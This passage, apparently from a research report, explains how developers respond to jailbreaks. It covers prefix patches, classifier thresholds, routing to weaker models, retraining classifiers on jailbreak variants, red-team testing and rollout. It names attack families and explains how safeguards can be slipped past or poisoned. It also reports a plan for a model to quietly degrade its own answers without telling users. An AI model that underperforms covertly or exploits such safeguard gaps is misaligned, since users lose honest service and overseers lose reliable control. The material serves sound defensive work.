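The training requires a safer reference model to imitate. It can come from a different company, because the method uses only its answers. Ideally, training would find the prefix P that minimises the following quantity, averaged over many prompts x:

KL( reference(· | x) ‖ deployed(· | P, x) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compares the two models' probabilities for the next token, and it is zero when those probabilities are identical. Companies often do not reveal them, so Arif and colleagues approximate the goal in two stages.

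In the first stage, the patch learns to reproduce the reference model's answers token by token. The second stage, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt: a preferred one from the reference model and a rejected one from the unpatched model. For each pair, the training program calculates

r = log [patched(preferred) / unpatched(preferred)] − log [patched(rejected) / unpatched(rejected)]

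where, for example, patched(preferred) is the probability of the preferred answer under the patched model. If r is positive, the patch has made the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Training minimises −log σ(βr), where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, usually 0.1, controls how strongly the preferences count. The researchers discarded pairs in which the two answers were about equally safe or the preferred answer was itself unsafe.

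Both stages were necessary. After imitation alone, the patch favoured the safer answer about half the time, no better than chance. Preference training alone made the answers safer but reduced the quality of the text.

The researchers tested patches against toxic language, gender bias and harmful requests on small models released in 2023 and 2024. The table gives some of the results.

| Risk and measure | Model | Unpatched | Patched | Reference |
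|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity: prompts with at least one toxic answer in 25 | LLaMA-2-7B | 99.2% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Toxicity: same measure | Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Bias: sentences with gendered words | Vicuna-13B | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Bias: imbalance in the probabilities of male and female words | Vicuna-13B | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Harmful requests: attack success rate | Mistral-7B | 70% | 0% | 0% |

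The patch removed gendered words from Vicuna-13B's sentences but barely reduced the model's underlying preference for one gender, from 0.45 to 0.43. The patch may therefore change a model's wording more than the tendencies behind it.

The patch reduced the attack success rate on harmful requests to zero on all three models tested, while a fixed written instruction left it between 28% and 57%. The three jailbreak methods tested succeeded every time against the unpatched models and those with the written instruction, but never against the patched models.

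These zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers had trained the unpatched models to comply with requests, so the patch restored missing refusals rather than repairing a well-defended system. One jailbreak method had only five tries per request, and another was used in a simplified form. Arif and colleagues say stronger attacks remain an open question. They did not measure how often the patched models refused harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would also score zero.

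Patching also usually made the models' text less fluent by the researchers' measure. On a test of general knowledge, the two Llama models' scores fell by less than one percentage point, but the score of a third model, Aya-23, fell from 49.4% to 44.0%.

A second patch can also undo much of the first. In a separate experiment on LLaMA-2-7B, 43% of prompts still got a toxic answer after a patch against toxicity. That rose to 58% after further training against gender bias, and to 85% after training against harmful requests as well. Averaging separately trained patches failed almost completely. A developer that faces a new jailbreak every few weeks would have to retest its protection against all the old ones after each patch.

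The method's main advantage is speed. Training used 1,079 examples and took about 1.7 hours of graphics-processor time, compared with about 96 hours for the reference model. The patch is a 4.71 MB file and makes the model about 2.5% slower. LoRA, a common method that adds small trainable parts inside the model, reduced toxicity by 73%, compared with 69% for the patch, but slowed the model by 24%. The researchers conclude that a developer could train and deploy a patch within hours if it has a safer model for the patch to imitate. A safer model may not exist when the model being patched is the company's newest.

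### Lowering the threshold

A classifier scores each request or answer, for instance from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more probable harm. The system blocks everything that scores at or above a threshold chosen by the developer, who can lower it without retraining the classifier.

Developers often set the threshold low even when no jailbreak is known. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, it explained its low threshold by placing requests on a scale from harmless through ambiguous to clearly harmful. Searching software for flaws is ambiguous, because both attackers and defenders do it. Anthropic wants to block ambiguous and harmful requests, but if the boundary sat exactly where the ambiguous ones begin, small classifier errors would let some of them through. The company therefore moves the boundary towards the harmless end, which also blocks a band of probably harmless requests called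 the safety margin.

The margin also makes minor jailbreaks less useful. If a jailbreak gets a request only slightly past the classifier, the attacker obtains content from the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic says the bypass that Amazon reported was of this kind. More serious jailbreaks get past the margin to harmful content.

An invented example shows what a wider margin costs. Suppose people send 100,000 biology requests a day, of which 100 are harmful.

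| Threshold | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | Harmless requests blocked, of 99,900 | Extra harmless requests blocked per extra harmful one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 100 | – |
| 0.6 | 75 | 500 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 90 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 97 | 10,000 | About 1,140 |

Each reduction catches fewer additional harmful requests and blocks many more harmless ones, because harmless requests are far more common at low scores.

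Now suppose the threshold is 0.6 and a new jailbreak lowers the score of every harmful request by 0.2. The classifier catches only the 50 harmful requests that would have scored at least 0.8 without the jailbreak. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.4, the classifier catches 75 again, but it also blocks 1,500 more harmless requests a day. If the jailbreak instead brought every harmful score close to zero, the developer would have to block nearly all biology requests to stop it.

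When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic intentionally blocked nearly all biology requests so that people could use the model for other purposes while it improved the classifier, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

### Sending requests to a weaker model

People lose less from a wide margin if they still get an answer. When a biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less capable of helping someone make a biological weapon. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company similarly sent high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released in February 2026, to the older GPT-5.2.

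Sending flagged requests to a weaker model cannot stop a jailbreak that the classifier misses, because that request never reaches the weaker model. The measure lets the developer lower the threshold for flagging with less disruption. It works only if the weaker model cannot give the dangerous help, which the developer has to check for each kind of misuse.

Both companies tell users when a different model has answered, but Anthropic planned to enforce its ban on using Claude to develop competing models without telling users. Willison (2026) quotes its announcement that Fable 5 would limit its own effectiveness in these cases, through methods that include changing the prompt. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Secrecy makes it harder for an attacker to test ways around a safeguard, but a legitimate user who gets a worse answer has no reason to suspect a false positive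 and report it.

### Restricting accounts and features

Suspending an account stops a known abuser without changing the service for anyone else, provided the developer can identify the right person. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a business that builds products on the company's most capable cyber models may temporarily lose access if suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the business gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access, though it can appeal if it needs access back before a seven-day period ends. OpenAI acknowledges that its systems occasionally flag legitimate security work.

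A suspended attacker can open another account, and anyone else who knows the jailbreak can keep using it. Switching off a feature, such as web browsing or the ability to run code, avoids this problem when the misuse depends on that feature. The inconvenience depends on how precise the control is. Huang and colleagues describe a flaw in one login method of a web server whose only available workaround disabled every login method. A developer that can turn off browsing only for flagged conversations will disrupt far fewer people than one that has to turn it off for everyone.

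### Verified access and withdrawal

A developer can keep a powerful model available to people with a legitimate need for it while excluding anonymous users. OpenAI began piloting this approach in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Individuals could verify their identity, and companies could request access for a whole team. People whose accounts OpenAI had restricted could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex this way. OpenAI also planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests, so that fewer people would need to verify themselves.

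A verification system is a fast interim measure only if the developer has built it in advance. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not verify nationality in real time. Verification also cannot stop someone who uses their real identity and intends harm.

Withdrawing a model stops all use of it through the developer's service, but people keep the answers they have already received. If the developer switches users to an older model, that model may have the same weakness. Products built on the withdrawn model may stop working, which could be dangerous if a hospital or emergency service relies on one. A developer can reduce this risk by agreeing on replacements with such customers in advance. Replacing a model can also take time. OpenAI's return to an earlier version of GPT-4o took a day because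 the company slowed the process to keep the service stable.

### Choosing a measure and lifting it

In 2025 Anthropic named four factors that affect its choice of response: how widely known the jailbreak is, how well it works, what each response would take to implement and how it would affect legitimate users. It did not say how it weighs them. The strengths and weaknesses of the measures suggest that a developer should use the mildest one that stops the jailbreak, including reworded versions, on every copy it controls. If severe harm could happen before the developer has tested the milder measures, it should start with a stronger one and relax it as test results come in.

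If a researcher privately reports a narrow jailbreak that gives attackers little help, the developer may not need an interim measure. If a universal jailbreak for biological weapons is circulating, the developer could, within hours, lower the blocking threshold far enough to catch most biology requests and send them to a weaker model. Engineers could then narrow the block as they learn which requests the jailbreak affects. If the jailbreak still worked, the developer would have to limit access to verified users or withdraw the model.

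A developer has more reason to spend time on a narrower interim measure when it expects the repair to take a long time. In the invented example, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 blocks 4,500 extra harmless requests over three days, but 135,000 over 90 days.

The developer can lift the interim measure once the lasting fix alone stops the jailbreak on every copy that the measure protects. Engineers have to test the fix with the measure switched off, or they cannot tell which of the two is blocking the attack. They can then restore normal service to a small share of users and watch for the jailbreak's return before restoring it to the rest.

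Sometimes a developer can lift only part of a measure. In August 2026, after several weeks of work, Anthropic narrowed its block on biology. It rewrote its rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests. In Anthropic's own tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results benefited most, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

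A fixed end date, like OpenAI's seven days, is reasonable for an account that the company may have suspended by mistake. A review date is better for a measure against a working jailbreak, because with a fixed end date the jailbreak becomes usable again if the fix is late. At the review, someone at the company has to renew the measure, replace it with a narrower one or show that the fix works without it.

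## Building and testing the fix

Interim measures limit harm while engineers build a safeguard that stops the jailbreak without blocking as many other requests. For most jailbreaks, they retrain a classifier. They collect a few examples of the jailbreak, have a language model write many more, add harmless requests, retrain, reset the threshold, test and release. The training can take less than an hour. Checking that the new classifier is good enough takes longer, because it can block every prompt in the original report and still miss the next attempt.

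### From a few examples to a new classifier

Engineers start with examples that work against the current safeguard, usually from a bounty report or the developer's own logs, though they can also make their own. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the networking company Cisco that turns published descriptions of attacks into training prompts, so the company does not have to wait for attackers to supply enough examples.

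A classifier trained on only a few examples could learn to recognise their topics or wording instead of the approach they share. Engineers therefore give a language model one example and ask it to apply the same approach to a different harmful request. Repeating this for many requests produces hundreds or thousands of variants that have little in common except the approach. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed repairing safeguards this way and called the generation of variants jailbreak proliferation.

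Some variants are no longer harmful. Peng and colleagues give an example that was meant to ask for help making a bomb but instead asked how to build a device that warns a community of an emergency. If engineers train the classifier on such a prompt labeled "harmful", they teach it to block a harmless question, so a person or another model has to check the variants before training.

If every training prompt in some unusual style is harmful, the classifier may learn to block the style itself. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese security company Sangfor avoids this. When its system repairs a classifier against a new jailbreak, it also writes harmless requests in the jailbreak's style. For a new harmful topic, such as gambling, it pairs requests for help with gambling with requests for material that discourages it.

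Retraining shifts a classifier's scores, so engineers also have to reset the threshold. Suppose the old classifier blocked 10 out of 10,000 harmless requests. Engineers can score the same 10,000 with the new classifier and put the threshold at the tenth-highest score, so it again blocks 10. If the new classifier then stops more attacks than the old one did, it has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Without this step, a lower attack success rate might only mean that the classifier blocks more of everything.

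Sometimes the fault is in the rules that determine which examples count as harmful. Anthropic writes these rules in a document it calls the classifier's constitution and generates training data from it. That is why Anthropic began narrowing Fable 5's biology block, described earlier, by rewriting the rules.

### The experiment behind the method

Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, New York University and MATS noted that people had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release. They proposed that developers accept that some jailbreaks will succeed and focus on blocking a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

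To test this, they built a benchmark from six published families of jailbreak: PAIR, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key, many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and Cipher. They applied each family to three separate sets of 100 harmful requests. The first set supplied the examples the defender was allowed to see. The second tested the repaired safeguard against the same form of each jailbreak, and the third against an altered form, like one an attacker might try after a repair.

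The jailbreaks targeted GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models. Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, checked requests before they reached each model. Another language model generated 1,000 variants for each jailbreak family, and Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using them. The table shows the results after the defender had seen one example from each family.

| Repair method | How it uses the examples and variants | Same form of jailbreak | Altered form |
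|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Trains Llama Guard 2 on them and on an equal number of harmless prompts | Success rate falls more than 240-fold | Falls more than 15-fold |
| Pattern filter | A language model writes text patterns that match them but not known harmless prompts | Falls more than 15-fold | Loses much of its effect |
| Simple statistical classifier | Converts each prompt into a list of numbers and learns which lists are typical of jailbreaks | Falls | Loses much of its effect |
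| Examples shown to the classifier | Gives Llama Guard 2 the five known attacks most similar to each new request | Falls | Loses less of its effect |
| Added text | A language model writes a reminder that the system attaches to the user's prompt | Falls | Sometimes works better than on the same form |

The retrained classifier reduced the average attack success rate by 99.6% for the same form and 93.6% for the altered form, the largest reduction of the five methods in both cases.

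The pattern filter did well until the jailbreak changed, because rewording the prompt is enough to get past it. The filter also has to avoid matching harmless prompts, which favours narrow patterns and probably makes this worse. A retrained classifier can use features of the request that survive rewording.

The retrained classifier needed the variants to work well. When the researchers trained it only on the original examples, repeated to fill the training set, 12% of attacks succeeded across both forms. With 1,000 variants per family, about 1.3% did. The same variants only halved the attack success rates against the pattern filter and the simple statistical classifier. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less than adding them did. The success rate against the retrained classifier was about 40% lower with the strongest model tested than with the weakest, but some of the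 steps up in capability between them raised it.

All five methods blocked more harmless prompts than before, though Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable. The retrained classifier's increase was minimal, partly because they had reset its threshold. They measured these increases on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that also supplied the harmless training prompts. Llama Guard 2 had probably never seen WildChat, so some of the improvement may have come from learning what its prompts look like. A developer's real traffic could contain harmless requests less like the training data.

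The experiment also did not test how attackers would respond to the repair. The researchers chose the altered jailbreaks in advance, so nobody was searching the retrained classifier for new weaknesses. They warn that attackers who know a developer's repair method might design jailbreaks to exploit it. *Rapid Poison* (2026) later showed that planted examples can corrupt the retraining. Sangfor has people confirm each new threat before a repair begins, partly to prevent this.

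### Anthropic's test on later attacks

Anthropic adopted the method for its own classifiers. In the May 2025 test described earlier, retraining on variants of older red-team prompts cut the success rate of newer prompts from 11% to 0.53%. These prompts came from people trying to beat Anthropic's classifiers, so they were probably more varied than attacks from six published families.

The split by date made the test more realistic, because developers also have to train on past attacks and face future ones. It also reduces a problem with random splits. Someone working on a jailbreak often submits many similar prompts, and a random split would put some of them in the training half and near copies in the test half, so the classifier could score well by memorizing them. As in the earlier experiment, the test was limited because the people who wrote the newer prompts were attacking the old classifier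 and had no opportunity to adapt to the new one.

Anthropic reported that creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours. Deployment could then take days. Since building and evaluating took at most 2 hours 40 minutes, a developer with a similar process would save little time by training faster. It could save much more by confirming reports sooner or speeding up the checks before release.

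The rise in false positives on difficult biology questions amounted to about one more blocked question in every 28. Engineers could miss such an increase if they measured false positives only on ordinary conversations, few of which concern advanced biology. They need a separate test for the harmless requests that most resemble the jailbreak's targets. In June 2026, Anthropic retrained a Fable 5 classifier to stop a technique that Amazon had reported. The company said the new version blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

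### When retraining is not enough

In its 2025 plan, Anthropic estimated that classifier adjustments would often be ready in one to ten days, while new kinds of defence or changes to the system's architecture would take weeks to months. It made these estimates when the safeguards were new.

A jailbreak belongs in the slower tier if the classifier could not recognise it even with the right training examples. The clearest reason is that the classifier never receives the information it needs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at Anthropic, whose earlier system used one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. The second did not receive the request, so it could not detect answers that looked harmless on their own but were harmful in context. Further testing revealed attacks that exploited this separation.

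Anthropic replaced the request classifier with one that reads each answer together with the request. Red-teamers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as in the earlier system. However, the new design used about 50% more computing power, so the company had to make it more efficient. It eventually adopted the probe-based design described earlier, which used 3.5% as much computing power for classification as the old system. The repair thus led to two further redesigns, each of which needed its own tests.

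Jailbreaks can be slow to fix for other reasons. Anthropic's draft severity scale mentions those that exploit "a fundamental capability" of the model. If legitimate users also need that capability, engineers cannot simply remove it. Fixes can also be delayed when the system generates poor variants of the attack. Sangfor's automatic system failed twice to repair its classifier against an attack in a language with little written material online, because the models that write its training data are weak in such languages.

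A developer may not know at first which tier a jailbreak belongs to. One round of retraining takes only hours, so it makes sense to try that first and start a redesign if the results are poor. Sangfor allows two retraining attempts before people take over, which prevents the system from retraining indefinitely on data that does not help.

### Systems built for repeated repairs

Cisco responds to a new attack in two stages. Analysts first write a pattern filter, which the company can release quickly, and engineers then retrain the classifiers. Swanda and colleagues write that the second stage takes several days to weeks, mostly because of the checks before release.

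A pattern filter is faster to check than a retrained classifier because it changes the outcome only for prompts that match the pattern. Engineers can search all the company's stored prompts and list every one the new filter would treat differently. Retraining can change a classifier's output on any prompt, including kinds nobody thought to test.

Cisco therefore never overwrites a classifier that customers are using. It installs the new version beside the old one and compares their verdicts on stored prompts. Specialists review the differences, and if many mistakes are of the same kind, they may correct them with another pattern. The new version then runs in shadow mode, where it classifies live traffic but its verdicts have no effect. Engineers check how many attacks it catches, how many harmless requests it would block and whether it flags noticeably more traffic overall. If the results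 are good, they move customers to the new version gradually, and they can return to the old one if something goes wrong.

Swanda and colleagues describe this process but don't report how well the repaired classifiers performed. Ming and colleagues give more figures for Sangfor, though these too are a company's account of its own product. Between April and June 2026, 15 new threats got past the classifier that Sangfor sells to businesses. Its automatic system successfully repaired the classifier against 14 of them, while the company's staff had previously managed three or four repairs a month. Ming and colleagues studied six of the repairs closely, three for new jailbreaks and three for harmful topics the classifier had not learned. Each took 16 hours, or 24 if the system added a second round of training, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand.

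| Step in a Sangfor repair | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| People confirm the threat and collect at least 30 examples | 2 hours |
| Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless samples | 5 hours |
| The system checks the samples and selects from them | 3 hours |
| The system trains the new classifier | 6 hours |
| Second round of training, in two of the six repairs | 8 hours |

These times exclude release reviews, which Ming and colleagues say now help determine how quickly Sangfor can respond. Like Anthropic's figures, they cover the building of a fix better than its deployment.

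To select training samples, the system has the current classifier judge each sample eight times. It keeps every sample that the classifier ever gets wrong or is unsure about, plus some of the easy ones. In the repair for gambling, it kept 2,740 of the 4,000 samples, and the classifier trained on them did slightly better than one trained on all 4,000. When the researchers kept only the difficult samples, the new classifier wrongly blocked 8.8% of harmless test requests, compared with 1.5% when they included easy ones.

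Sangfor decides automatically whether to release each repair. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of blocked requests that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful requests that the classifier blocks:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is scaled to run from 0 to 100. The new classifier must score at least 95 on the new threat, and its score on any earlier threat may fall by no more than 5 points. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new training data. If it fails in any other way, the system adds the second round of training.

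A single score is convenient for an automatic system but can hide important failures. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and a classifier gets 5% of each wrong. It scores 95 and passes. In the invented example from the discussion of thresholds, people send 99,900 harmless biology requests a day, and this classifier would wrongly block about 5,000 of them. It would also let through one harmful request in 20, which may be tolerable for gambling but not for biological weapons.

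The rule about earlier threats also compares each classifier only with the one before it, so a score could fall by 5 points at every repair without breaking the rule. That did not happen at Sangfor, where the sixth version still scored at least 96 on all six threats. One reason is that each repair trains a fresh model on the data kept from all previous repairs. A developer could close this gap in the rule by comparing each new score with the best earlier score for the same threat.

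Other researchers have tried to make repairs smaller or automate them. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that updates itself when it detects prompts unlike those it was trained on. In the original tests, it typically needed two small updates to reach its best performance against a new jailbreak, and it retained most of what it had learned before. When Ming and colleagues tested it on Sangfor's six threats, it never adapted to two of them, because the harmful requests looked like ordinary traffic and did not trigger an update.

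*GuardrailAgent* (2026) instead maintains libraries of known jailbreaks and published attack methods. Software refreshes these libraries without human work, on a schedule the operator chooses, such as weekly or monthly. If the schedule is weekly, a jailbreak that appears just after a refresh won't be added for nearly a week. Neither system would help much with a jailbreak that somebody keeps private and uses in requests that look normal.

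### How a fix can pass and still fail

Suppose a researcher reports a new jailbreak with three example prompts, and engineers build three candidate fixes. Candidate A is a pattern filter that matches a phrase in the examples. Candidate B is a classifier retrained on 1,000 variants of the jailbreak and on harmless requests that don't use its unusual style. Candidate C is trained on the same variants and better-chosen harmless requests, but without the data from earlier repairs. The results below are invented.

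| Test | Before the repair | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported prompts that succeed, of 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New variants that succeed | 60% | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Harmless requests in the same style that are blocked | 2% | 2% | 40% | 3% |
| Older jailbreak prompts that succeed | 1% | 1% | 1% | 15% |

All three candidates stop the reported prompts, so a developer that tested only those prompts might release any of them. But an attacker can get past A by rewording the prompt, B blocks many people who happen to write in the same style, and C makes old jailbreaks work again. A developer therefore needs several kinds of test, though even a candidate that passed all four might fail against an attacker who studied it. The developer should set the pass marks before seeing the results, because pressure to lift a disruptive interim measure could otherwise lead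 it to accept a weak fix.

Engineers can set aside some attack variants before training and use them only for testing. If the same language model wrote both the training and test variants, the two sets may share similar patterns, so it is better to include test variants from another model or from people. If a classifier blocks all of 100 independent attempts, the true attack success rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above 0.53%, the figure from Anthropic's test, engineers would need about 565 attempts with no successes.

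Developers can test a fix on later attacks by other people. Anthropic's split by date is one version of this test. Cunningham and colleagues used another when they compared classifier designs on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used for training. A harder version leaves whole types of jailbreak out of the training data. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a small classifier this way and found that the more a jailbreak's strategy differed from the others, the less likely the classifier was to catch it. Success against later versions of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a fix will stop unfamiliar ones.

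**A fresh red team.** All the tests so far use attacks chosen before the repair was made. A red team can study the repaired safeguard and adapt its attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that evaluations without capable attackers risk giving developers a false sense of security, and that people currently often succeed where automated attacks fail. A good test should therefore include skilled people who know about the repair and have time to work around it.

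In about 1,736 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts, participants found one serious weakness in Anthropic's latest design. Cunningham and colleagues define a serious weakness as an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Nobody found a jailbreak in this design that worked on all eight. In the oldest system, participants found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts.

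The new design is probably stronger, but the counts of serious weaknesses are small. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious weaknesses on average. If findings were independent, a design no stronger than the old one would still have about a 12% chance of showing one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some rounds of testing, which makes comparisons less certain.

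An intermediate version shows that one red team may not be enough. No participant in Anthropic's bounty found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions in detail. Expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Outside teams sometimes help developers with this kind of testing. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies says his team found attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and on Anthropic's classifiers, and worked with both companies to fix them.

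Red teams can also measure how much an attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models under identical conditions. It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below $14,000, but jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. A developer that measured this cost before and after a repair could tell whether the repair had made attacks much harder or only forced attackers to make a small change.

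Engineers can check for false positives on stored requests, but a shadow run on live traffic is more informative because it includes requests they would not have thought of. Anthropic ran its latest classifier design in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. That figure covers all traffic, so it can't be used to work out how often the classifiers would have blocked a particular group, such as biologists.

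Measuring the false positive rate also requires reliable labels. Swanda and colleagues point out that if the labels' error rate is higher than the false positive rate a developer wants, the measurement is useless. For example, if 0.5% of the requests in a test set labeled harmless are actually harmful, a perfect classifier will appear to have a false positive rate of 0.5%, ten times the share that Anthropic's classifiers flagged.

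A new repair can undo an earlier one, as happened with the learned prefixes, so older jailbreaks need retesting. Before releasing its classifiers in May 2025, Anthropic tested them on about 10,000 prompts, made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. The classifiers blocked either the prompt or the answer in 99.7% of cases. They also stopped 98.3% of the attacks that had succeeded in an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the previous system.

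Testing a fix against old jailbreaks one at a time may miss some weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the universal jailbreaks found in two leading models combined simple techniques that were already public. A developer could have repaired its classifier against each technique separately and still been vulnerable to several used together. The test set should therefore include combinations of older jailbreaks, and engineers should add each new jailbreak to it after fixing the classifier.

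A developer that evaluates its own repair has a reason to declare it finished, especially if a model is offline or many users are complaining about an interim measure. An outside retest reduces that problem. For Fable 5, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards, so government testers could compare them directly instead of relying on Anthropic's figure for the one technique it had set out to block.

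## Getting the fix to every deployed copy

A developer can quickly install a tested fix on servers it runs itself, but cloud companies, customers and private individuals control many other copies. How long they take to install the fix depends partly on what it changes. A classifier runs beside the model, so whoever operates the servers can replace it without changing the model. Improved refusal training changes the model's parameters, so users have to move to a new version, and the developer may have promised some of them that their version would stay the same.

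| Where the model runs | Who installs the fix | Main delay | Can the developer force old copies off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | Staged release | Yes |
| Cloud reseller | The developer or the cloud company, depending on who operates the servers | A second round of testing and release | Often only with the reseller's help |
| Fixed version that a customer has chosen | The server operator for a classifier, the customer for a new model | Notice periods | Yes, usually after notice |
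| Fine-tuned copy on the developer's servers | The same, but the customer has to repeat the fine-tuning for a new model | Retraining and retesting | Yes, by shutting down the original model |
| Private or offline installation | The customer's staff | Approval and manual transfer | Rarely |
| Phone or other device | The maker of the app or operating system, if the user accepts the update | Devices that are offline, full or too old | Only if the app has to connect to a server |
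| Open-weight model | Whoever runs the copy | Many people never install it | No |

### Staged release

Even on its own servers, a developer may not want to switch every user at once. In a staged release, it sends a small share of traffic to the new version, watches for errors and false positives, and then increases the share. A shadow run, described earlier, gives engineers a rough count of the harmless requests a new classifier would block, but it doesn't show how people and software will react to the blocks. A customer's program might crash when the classifier blocks a request, or keep resending it.

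The first stage has to last long enough for a problem to become visible. Suppose a service handles a million requests an hour and the old classifier flags 0.05% of them, the rate Anthropic measured for its latest design. If 1% of traffic goes to a new classifier, engineers should expect about five flags an hour if it is no stricter than the old one, and ten if it flags twice as many requests. Random variation can easily hide that difference in a single hour. After six hours the expected counts are 30 and 60, which engineers are unlikely to confuse. A problem that affects only a small group of users, such as biologists, would take longer to notice.

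During a staged release, the jailbreak still works on traffic that the old classifier handles. If the developer moves 1% of traffic to the new classifier for six hours, 10% for the next 12 and 50% for a day before it switches everyone, the release takes 42 hours. Averaged over all traffic, this is the same as exposing the whole service for about 29 hours. A determined attacker can use the jailbreak for closer to the full 42 hours. If the system assigns requests to the two versions at random, the attacker can resend a request until it reaches the old one, and if it assigns whole accounts, the attacker can open several. The developer could move suspicious accounts to the new classifier first, but it would then need a separate group of ordinary users to measure false positives.

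Staged release also makes time to patch ambiguous. A developer that measures until the fix reaches 1% of traffic would report a time 42 hours shorter than a developer that measures until full coverage.

If the new version malfunctions, engineers can roll back to the old one, but the jailbreak will then work again. That is another reason to keep the interim measure running until the fix has covered all traffic without trouble for a while. For a critical jailbreak, it may be better to release the fix to everyone immediately and reduce the false positives afterwards.

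### Cloud resellers

Many businesses buy access to a model through a cloud company they already use. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Anthropic operates its models itself on Microsoft Foundry, on one Amazon Web Services (AWS) service and on one Google Cloud service. On Amazon Bedrock and a second Google service, the cloud company operates them and sets its own retirement dates. The distinction concerns retirement, but the company that operates the servers probably also has to install a new classifier. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services before it returned to the cloud platforms.

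Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to document how its models would meet its safety criteria in a partner's environment, where safeguards might differ. Anthropic kept that documentation confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how long a partner may take to install a fix. The company also planned to keep an inventory of its deployed models and to test whether safeguards worked consistently across its products. Without an accurate inventory, a developer can believe a rollout is complete while a forgotten service still runs the old classifier. Anthropic had a similar gap when its biological classifiers did not cover the contractor platforms.

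A model can also stay in use elsewhere after its developer stops offering it. In mid-2026 Microsoft planned to retire OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from its commercial cloud on 14 October 2026 and from its US government cloud on 14 October 2027. OpenAI will shut the model down on its own service on 14 January 2027. If GPT-4.1 had a weakness that only a new model could fix, government customers could still be using it nine months after OpenAI's customers had lost access. Few attackers can get an account on a government cloud, so this delay is less dangerous than the same delay on a public one.

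Resellers can also drop a model before its developer does. The data company Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* scheduled Claude Opus 4 for removal on 1 May, more than six weeks before Anthropic retired it.

### Fixed versions and notice periods

A business that builds a product on a model often requests a particular dated version, called version pinning, so that the product does not change behavior without warning. The server operator can still put a new classifier in front of a pinned version, though the customer may notice more blocked requests. A fix to the model's parameters reaches the customer only when the customer switches versions.

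Providers eventually shut old versions down, usually after a notice period. AWS's *Model lifecycle* gives two standard periods for models added to Bedrock from 7 September 2026. Microsoft publishes a minimum period for its government cloud, and DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, allows much less time than the others.

| Provider | Which models | Notice before shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Generally available | At least 6 months |
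| OpenAI | Specialised variants and image models | At least 3 months |
| OpenAI | Previews | Possibly as little as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | Publicly released | At least 60 days |
| AWS | New models on Bedrock | 6 months for most, 45 days for the others |
| Microsoft | Azure Government | At least 60 days |
| DigitalOcean | Models on its platform | 14 days |

These periods give customers time to test a replacement, but providers don't always have to wait for them to end. OpenAI makes an exception when safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown, and Microsoft reserves the right to an "emergency retirement with shortened notice" if a model has a security problem. Anthropic lists no exception, but it suspended Fable 5 without notice when the US government ordered it to restrict access.

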